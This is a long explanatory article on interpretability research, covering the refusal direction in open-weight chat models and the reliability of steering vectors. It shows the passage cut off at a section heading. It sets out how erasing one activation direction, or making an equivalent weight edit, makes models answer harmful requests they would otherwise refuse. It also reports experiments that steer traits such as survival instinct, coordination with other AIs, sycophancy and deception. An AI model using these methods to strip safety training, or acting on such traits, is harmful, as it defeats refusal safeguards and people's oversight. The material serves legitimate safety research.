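# The refusal direction and steering vectors in open language models, and why they were easier to verify than circuits

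## Background: activations, directions and circuits

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a chat model is one trained further to hold conversations and refuse certain requests. The refusal direction is a pattern in a chat model's internal numbers. Researchers can erase it to make the model stop refusing harmful requests, or add it to make the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a pattern in each of thirteen chat models. Their method is one of a family that use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output.

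### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" stands for. The block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. After it comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it on. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving out some details,

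$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention uses only the current token and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

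The residual stream is the vector that each token carries through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, and that does no processing itself. At any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and a layer's output stays there unless a later layer removes it. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at a given layer. In work on refusal, it is usually the residual stream at that layer.

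Steering is simple because each layer works by adding a vector to the residual stream. Steering adds another vector, and all later layers compute with the sum.

### Concepts as directions

There is no particular reason for a single entry of the residual stream to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation extends along it. In two dimensions, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If that direction stood for "this text is French", a larger number would mean that the text was more clearly French.

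One activation can extend along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn". There are probably more concepts than dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference, so a push along one direction may disturb others.

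The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. It grew out of older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that the differences between paired words such as king and queen all lie along one line. The second is that a linear formula applied to the activation predicts the concept, for instance whether the output will be in French. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves the rest alone, so that the output switches from English to French but is still about a man. The paper proves that these three notions are connected, given a suitable way of measuring angles in the space.

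Their proof covers only the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions, and the most effective steering, in the middle of the network (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Nobody has yet explained why. The evidence that a given concept, such as refusal, has a direction in a middle layer is therefore experimental, and researchers have to collect it separately for each concept.

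The hypothesis that all concepts are directions is false, because some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weaker hypothesis, that some concepts are directions, is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a failed case is not one of those concepts. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. The choice of concept can make a large difference. When researchers used a linear formula to read the activations of a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, they could tell whether a square held a black or a white piece 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they instead read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

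### Refusal training and open weights

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. To turn it into an assistant that helps with ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen material. They may train it on example answers or use preference optimisation, which makes the answers that raters prefer more likely. The thirteen models that Arditi and colleagues studied include examples of both approaches.

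Fine-tuning of this sort adjusts the model's weights, the same learned numbers that encode its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, rather than attaching a separate filter. It also teaches the model a chat template, a fixed format in which marker tokens show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The markers after the user's message are a natural place to look for refusal, because at that point the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

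An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and edit. The user of a closed model sends text and gets text back, and the company can filter both. Someone with the weights can record every activation, alter activations while the model runs, or edit the weights themselves. They can also leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that often include safety rules. Arditi and colleagues showed that a simple edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as erasing the refusal direction during each run, so the change can be permanent. Refusal training in an open model therefore has to withstand users who can do all of this.

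### Reading a representation and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that a model may refuse a request because it detects toxicity, or only because the request mentions certain demographic groups, as toxic requests often do. A probe could score well in either case. A model that relied on the mention of a group would refuse harmless questions and answer many harmful ones.

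To tell such cases apart, an experimenter has to intervene, that is, set the activation to some other value and see whether the output changes. Mueller and colleagues use the vocabulary of causal mediation analysis. A mediator is an intermediate variable through which an input affects an output, and its indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $m$ a measure of the output, $z$ the candidate mediator and $z_1$ its natural value. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.95, and with probability 0.05 once someone has altered one component of its activations. The indirect effect of that component is 0.90. To say that a direction "mediates" refusal is to say that interventions on it have large effects of this kind.

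"Necessary" and "sufficient" also have special meanings here. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains them for experiments that overwrite activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another. A component is necessary to maintain a behaviour if corrupting it breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient to restore the behaviour if putting its proper activation back into a corrupted run brings the behaviour back.

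Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one destroys it, so both are necessary. But if both are corrupted, repairing only one does not restore the output. If the output needs only one of them, repairing either is enough, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B takes over. An experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that A did not matter. Transformers contain backups of this sort.

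Arditi and colleagues call the refusal direction necessary and sufficient in much the same sense, since erasing it suppresses refusal and adding it produces refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, consider these terms too strong. They take necessity to mean that the model would have responded differently to a particular prompt without the component, which average effects over a set of prompts cannot establish. A successful intervention also does not show that no other component would have worked as well. In their terms, steering finds a control handle, but this does not establish that the model's own computation uses the same variable. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

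The criticism is a fair objection to the word "mediates", at least where readers take it to mean that someone has found *the* mechanism of refusal. It is a much weaker objection to the plainer claim that erasing a particular direction stops a particular model from refusing a particular set of requests. Researchers can test that claim just by erasing the direction and checking whether the model still refuses.

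### Top-down and bottom-up research

Top-down interpretability starts from a behaviour or a concept and looks for a representation that controls it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argued for this approach in *Representation Engineering*, using honesty as their main example. They compared a model's activations on prompts that called for honesty with those on reference prompts, extracted a direction from the contrast, and used it to monitor and change the model. Making models more honest in this way raised their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over their unaided answers. The typical claim can be put in everyday terms, for example that strengthening a direction makes the model more honest, but it doesn't specify which parts of the network produce the direction and which respond to it.

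Bottom-up research starts from a model's parts, and its central idea is the circuit, a small subgraph of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach by tracing how a car detector in an image-recognition network draws on detectors for wheels and windows.

The standard example of a circuit in a language model involves sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes such sentences correctly about 80 per cent of the time, a figure that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) confirms. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour in *Interpretability in the Wild* with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. These include "name-mover" heads, which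 promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one. This explanation is much more detailed than a claim about honesty because it specifies what each part does. Wang and colleagues reported that their tests supported the explanation but also exposed gaps in it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bottom-up work, which starts with a model's components and looks for their roles, from top-down work, which starts with a role and looks for the components that fill it. Top-down researchers can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for, which is a handicap if models solve problems in unfamiliar ways. One small network learned to do modular (clock-style) addition with Fourier transforms, and researchers understood the method only after reverse-engineering the network. Zou and colleagues object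 to bottom-up work, arguing that finding circuits takes a great deal of manual labour and that networks which keep working after whole layers are removed may not divide into circuits at all.

Within months of the 2024 result on refusal, many people outside the original team had erased the direction in models they chose themselves and seen refusals disappear. The circuit for John and Mary is older and belongs to a far smaller model, but researchers still dispute how much of it to believe and whether a different set of components would explain the behaviour equally well. Both claims rest on the same basic experiment, changing numbers inside a model and watching the output, so the method doesn't explain the difference. Access doesn't explain it either, because the weights of GPT-2 small are as open as those of any model in the refusal study.

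## Steering vectors: how they are built and which results held up

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can build a steering vector within minutes. It takes two contrasting sets of prompts, one layer of the model and some averaging. Four papers made the technique popular in 2023, mostly with tests on a few small models. From 2024, other researchers tested it on more behaviours, inputs and models. They found that some vectors work well, but others shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on up to half of inputs.

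### Building and adding the vector

Corrigibility is the willingness of an AI system to let people change it. One test question states that the model's developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. An experimenter makes two prompts from this question, one ending with the letter of the consenting answer and one with the other letter, and does the same with several hundred more questions.

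The experimenter then runs every prompt through the model and saves the activation at one layer $l$, at the token of the answer letter. The difference-in-means is the average activation on the positive prompts minus the average on the negative ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_l(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_l(x_j^-),$$

where $a_l(x)$ is the saved activation for prompt $x$. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as the wording of the questions and the chat template, adds the same amount to both averages and drops out. What remains is anything that differs consistently between them, including things the experimenter did not intend. If the consenting answer were always (A), $v$ would partly stand for the letter A, so experimenters shuffle the letters.

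Activation addition is the step that uses the vector. While the model writes an answer, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ at the chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the opposite behaviour. If $\hat v$ is the direction of $v$, then $h' \cdot \hat v = h \cdot \hat v + \alpha \lVert v \rVert$, and the part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ does not change. In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) extended 2 units along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A steering vector of length 3 along that direction is (1.8, 2.4). Adding it once gives (3.8, 3.4), which extends 5 units along the direction, and adding it twice gives 8 units. The activation changes linearly with $\alpha$, but behaviour need not change in proportion, because the later layers are nonlinear.

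Experimenters also have to choose which layer and which tokens to edit. They usually choose the layer by testing every layer on held-out questions. Some edit the start of the prompt, some the last token, and some every token after the prompt.

Raising $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour up to a point, but too much makes the text incoherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this for 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The trait was most pronounced at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily to near zero. A few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, kept improving under stronger steering. One reason the text becomes incoherent is that each layer rescales an activation to a standard size before using it, so a larger $\alpha v$ leaves a smaller share of the rescaled activation to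 carry information about the prompt.

A second weakness is that the push is the same whatever the model was already doing. Two activations at −1 and 4 along the direction move to 2 and 7 after a push of 3, so the same $\alpha$ can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, consider this a major limitation of the method, because the strength setting alone doesn't determine how the steered model behaves. Directional ablation avoids the problem when the goal is to remove a behaviour, because it sets every activation's component along the direction to zero.

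### The papers of 2023

The 2023 results are now dated, and they come mostly from models that were small even then. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and a declaration of love when steered. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

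Turner and colleagues tried various pairs of prompts until they had good ones and showed the best of three completions, so their printed examples are weak evidence of how often the method works. The effects they measured were more modest. In a later version of the paper, they tested steering on film reviews with OPT, Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model. Steering raised the share of positive reviews that received a negative continuation from 17.5 to 43.2 per cent. It also made the text less fluent, raising its perplexity from about 9 to 24, as measured by a separate model (lower perplexity means more natural text). On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112.

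A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs, using the multiple-choice format described above. They built vectors for seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, and tested each on 50 questions not used to build it. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The last column gives this probability when a system prompt told the model to show the behaviour, without any steering.

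| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
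| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions. The seventh was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and it lowered the score slightly whether the experimenters added or subtracted it. Side effects were small. On a two-option version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered models gave it between 0.57 and 0.65.

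Choosing a letter in a multiple-choice test is very different from writing an answer, so Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers on a ten-point scale. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for immediate reward raised the rating from 1.65 to 4.38, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 0.20. Refusal later became the best-known success of steering, but at this strength its vector barely changed the rating, which was 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 without it and 4.62 with it added. They report that steering did change free-form answers for all seven behaviours over the range of strengths they tried.

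The other two papers of 2023 were about truthfulness. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that a probe on the activations of Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model itself answered questions on TruthfulQA. If the activations already contained this information, shifting them might make the model's answers more truthful.

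Li and colleagues pushed on individual attention heads. They trained a probe on every head, kept the 48 whose probes were most accurate, and shifted the output of each by

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the head's "truthful" direction and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. The scaling by $\sigma$ makes the push comparable across heads. Since the shift is the same for every input, anyone can also write it permanently into the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output.

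The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model that always answered "I have no comment" would never give a false answer. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent, but raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the test only from 27.8 to 31.9 per cent. As $\alpha$ increased, the combined score rose and then fell, partly because the model declined to comment on more questions.

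A control experiment in the same paper matters more for later work. Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA, choosing the best strength for each. The model scored 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with the directions the probes had learned, and 42.3 with the difference-in-means direction. Random directions therefore had almost no effect, and the difference-in-means direction steered better than the probe directions, even though the probe directions classify better.

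Zou and colleagues reached the same conclusion on a different problem, judging which of two situations is better for the people in them. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, was the most accurate classifier, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. The difference-in-means did best overall across classification, steering and removal. A plausible explanation is that a classifier can exploit any small feature that happens to separate the two sets, whereas the difference-in-means follows how the activations move between them.

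The best-known result from their work, a gain of 18.1 points on TruthfulQA, comes from a steering vector computed separately for each question. They ran the model once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, then added the difference in activations. This more than tripled the computation and raised the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat from 35.9 to 54.0 per cent. A fixed vector, the same for every question, raised that model to 42.4 per cent and the 7-billion-parameter version by 3.1 points.

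### Inputs that move the wrong way

Nearly all the numbers above are averages. Steering can raise an average by shifting every input's result a little, or by shifting most a lot and the rest in the wrong direction. This difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on steering. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined inputs individually in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, most about a model's persona, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

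Their measure uses logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. For each question they computed

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is the "steerability" of that question. If $m$ climbs steadily from −1 to 2 over the range, the slope is 1. A negative slope means that the vector makes the behaviour less likely, and Tan and colleagues call such inputs anti-steerable.

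Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. In one of the corrigibility datasets, most slopes were close to a single high value. In the dataset for preference for immediate reward, which looks like a clear success in the table above, the slopes formed two clusters. This pattern was common among the datasets with a low typical slope.

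Some of the variation between inputs came from the answer format, not the behaviour being steered. In the corrigibility dataset, steering worked better when the corrigible answer was labelled B, and in a self-awareness dataset it worked better when the target answer was labelled A. Some datasets had a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so this usual precaution doesn't remove the bias. These biases accounted for much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

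They also changed the prompts, for instance by adding a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it would not otherwise do.

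Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with the same Llama model. They built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. All seven ways of writing the training prompts gave a positive average effect, and none was clearly better than the rest.

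These counts are a harsh standard in one respect, because they count a slight fall in an input's score the same as a large one, and neither necessarily changes the model's answer. But a vector that lowers the score on half of its inputs hasn't captured the behaviour in any useful sense, however good its average effect looks.

### Three related methods on many models

All the evidence so far comes from a few models, mostly versions of Llama. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three methods uses a difference-in-means, and only one adds a vector.

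DoLa picks the next token by comparing the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favouring tokens whose probability has grown in between, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. The original DoLa paper used the first generation of Llama and reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 on one TruthfulQA measure for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the calculation left out a step that turns scores into probabilities, and with that step the model reaches only 0.52. Among the other nine models that Da Silva and colleagues tried, only Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, improved much on TruthfulQA. Qwen 2 72B dropped from 0.63 to 0.46.

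The other two methods try to compress the examples in a prompt into one vector. A prompt might list several countries with their capitals and then a new country. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts, and the experimenter adds it to the activation of a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole activation saved from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in the new prompt. One formula covers both:

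$$h \leftarrow a\,h + \lambda v,$$

with $a = 1$ for function vectors and $a = 0$ for task vectors. In the second case nothing of the original activation survives at that position.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on eleven tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They compared the results with each model's accuracy when given five examples in its prompt. With the original settings, function vectors recovered at least 90 per cent of that accuracy in 20 per cent of the combinations of model and task. A long search for better settings raised this share to 52 per cent. Task vectors reached the same level in 35 per cent of combinations, and worked decently in all seven of the larger models they were tested on. No factor that Da Silva and colleagues examined, including architecture, explained why results differed so much between similar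 models.

The tasks here have right answers, and a vector must make the model perform an operation, whereas a vector for a trait such as corrigibility only has to make one kind of answer more likely. This is therefore not a failed replication of trait steering. The risk of generalising from one family of models still applies to trait vectors, though. DoLa looked like a general method until someone ran it outside the first Llama models. The 2024 claim about refusal is much less exposed to this risk because it covers a dozen models from several families.

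### Steering compared with prompting

Users can often just ask a model for what they want, so for many purposes a steering vector is useful only if it works better than a well-written instruction. The results published in 2023 were mixed. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the vector beat the system prompt on four of seven behaviours. Using both scored higher than either alone on five, but not on sycophancy or refusal. Li and colleagues compared their method with a prompt that contained example questions and answers. LLaMA scored 49.5 per cent with the prompt, 43.5 with steering, and 51.4 with both. Turner and colleagues found that prompting made OPT more toxic, but OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so this was a weak test of prompting.

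In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison on two of Google's instruction-following models, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They sampled 500 short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in each model. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 texts expressing it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast. Each method then had to work the concept into the model's answers to everyday instructions.

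A judge model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero, so a method could not score well by forcing the concept into gibberish. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored the results on the other half, so that a lucky setting would not inflate a method's score.

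Prompting performed best, fine-tuning came second, and difference-in-means trailed both. The only vector method that came close to the top two was Wu and colleagues' own, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. The sparse autoencoder did worse than difference-in-means. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a user steers by turning up one of those features. Many people had hoped it would work well for steering because it finds its features without labelled examples.

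A later result is more favourable to sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices alongside the original weights. Their result concerns how well people had been choosing features, and doesn't change prompting's lead over difference-in-means.

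This benchmark favours prompting because most of its concepts are things a chat model will write about on request. Bas and Novak covered a wider range, with 50 behaviours in five categories. They built vectors at one middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the target behaviour.

| Category | Steering | Prompting the Llama model |
|---|---|---|
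| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model has to recall facts about her life, and adding one vector doesn't retrieve them. Some misaligned behaviours responded especially well to steering. It raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, perhaps because a request to make things up conflicts with a chat model's training, and steering doesn't rely on a request.

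Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored much lower than prompted ones, with 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with roughly 80 and 88. The study used only one model and one layer, and it does not name its comparison models consistently. Its section on strength also ranks stock characters above personality traits, but its table shows the reverse. The gap of nearly 40 points for public figures is large enough to trust despite these problems, but the lead of two or three points for personality and misalignment is not, so it is safer to call those two categories a draw.

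Steering vectors can also detect a behaviour, through their dot product with an activation, and they compare better with other methods at this than at causing the behaviour. In *AxBench*, methods of this kind, including difference-in-means, were the best at detecting concepts. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, worked on persona vectors in 2025 with the aim of both monitoring and controlling character traits relevant to safety. Bas and Novak took their procedure for extracting vectors from that work. In 2024, Anthropic had also tried to reduce social bias by steering individual features. According to Da Silva and colleagues, that experiment showed that targeted steering often has unpredictable effects and can damage a model's general abilities.

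### Which behaviours steer reliably

Steering works best on dispositions, such as agreeableness or corrigibility, and worst on behaviours that require the model to recall specific knowledge or play a full character. Success still varies a great deal among dispositions, and the name of the behaviour doesn't reliably predict it. Steering barely changed sycophancy in Panickssery's multiple-choice test, but sycophancy was among the most steerable behaviours in Bas and Novak's test, which used a different model and different prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their models, which suggests that success depends a lot on how a dataset defines the behaviour.

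The most useful predictor comes from the activations that go into the vector. Each pair of prompts $i$ gives its own difference, $d_i = a_l(x_i^+) - a_l(x_i^-)$, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues measured how well each one agrees with the average by its cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In the six most steerable datasets the differences agreed closely with the steering vector. In the six least steerable they scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Higher agreement went with larger effects and with fewer inputs moving the wrong way.

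Averaging the differences between pairs can produce a vector that matches none of them. If half of the pairs differ by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1), the second component cancels out and the average is (1, 0). More data would only estimate that average more precisely, so a vector can be stable across samples and still steer badly. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples vary widely from one sample to the next, while vectors built from 200 or more are almost identical.

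Their other predictor is how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. They measured this with the discriminability index $d'$, which compares the distance between the two averages with the spread around them. The activations form two tight, separate groups in datasets that steer well and overlapping groups in datasets that steer badly.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, since they found no relation between how far apart positive and negative examples are and how well steering works (a correlation of −0.045 over 50 behaviours). But they measured only the size of the difference. The averages of two groups can be far apart even when the individual activations vary so much that the groups overlap, and a large average difference doesn't mean that the individual differences point in similar directions. Steering seems to depend on consistency, and size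 without consistency doesn't predict whether it will work.

A person who builds a vector can check both of Braun's measures before steering anything. The measures' reliability is less certain, because the evidence consists of correlations across 36 multiple-choice datasets in one model from 2023. Researchers also haven't settled why some behaviours lack a consistent direction. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the model represents these behaviours in a non-linear way that no single vector can approximate. Tan and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that the datasets may be too small or too poor, or that what people regard as one behaviour may be several inside the model.

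Even a consistent direction may not be the only one that works. When Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour from differently written prompts, some pairs had a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, meaning they were nearly perpendicular, but steered about equally well. Both vectors in such a pair are control handles in Joshi and colleagues' sense, but neither is necessarily the variable that the model itself uses.

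## The experiments that found the refusal direction

Panickssery and colleagues could change how Llama 2 answered multiple-choice questions about refusal, but their vector did not reliably get it to comply with harmful requests in open conversation. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues also started from a difference in means, and got thirteen chat models to answer harmful requests that the models normally refuse. They took the difference between harmful and harmless requests instead of between multiple-choice answers. They also erased the resulting direction from the models' activations, where earlier work had mostly added or subtracted a vector. They had originally planned to find a circuit for refusal, and turned to directions when they learned little from the circuit.

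The models come from five families and have between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

| Family | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Example answers |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Example answers |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

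All of them date from 2023 or the first months of 2024.

### Choosing one direction per model

The method needs a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and about a hundred of each is enough. Arditi and colleagues took the harmful ones from public collections that researchers use to test safety training, and the harmless ones from the everyday requests used to train the Alpaca model.

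The model reads each prompt in its chat template without generating a reply. The experimenter saves every layer's activations at each marker token between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Each combination of marker position and layer gives one candidate direction, which is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless prompts.

A model with 32 layers and five marker tokens therefore yields 160 candidate directions. Many are useless, such as those from the first layers, where the model has hardly begun to process the request. Arditi and colleagues exclude the last layers because erasing a direction there might only make words such as "sorry" less likely, without changing the decision to refuse.

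The researchers test the remaining candidates on prompts that weren't used to compute the averages. Erasing a good candidate must make the model start to answer harmful requests while leaving its predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged, and adding it must make the model start to refuse harmless requests. Most refusals begin in one of a few ways, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so the researchers measure refusal by the probability of those first tokens, which is faster than generating full answers. They use the best candidate as the model's refusal direction in all later tests.

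*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure on newer models. In many of them, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidate directions damaged the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much to be usable. Someone who skipped the selection step and picked a layer at random could easily conclude that the method had failed.

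Picking the best of many candidates can also make a method look better than it is, since one candidate may do well by luck. That is unlikely here, partly because the final tests use a third set of prompts, separate from those used to produce the candidates and to choose between them. In addition, in a preliminary version of the work, Arditi and colleagues chose the direction only by how well erasing it suppressed refusal. Adding the same direction still produced refusals, which they had not selected for.

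They also analyzed the activations without using the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of points varies most. In Gemma 7B, from the middle layers onwards, this line was enough to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference-in-means. This confirms that the gap between the two groups is large and simple in shape. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the result would look the same if the line represented harm.

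### Erasing the direction and adding it

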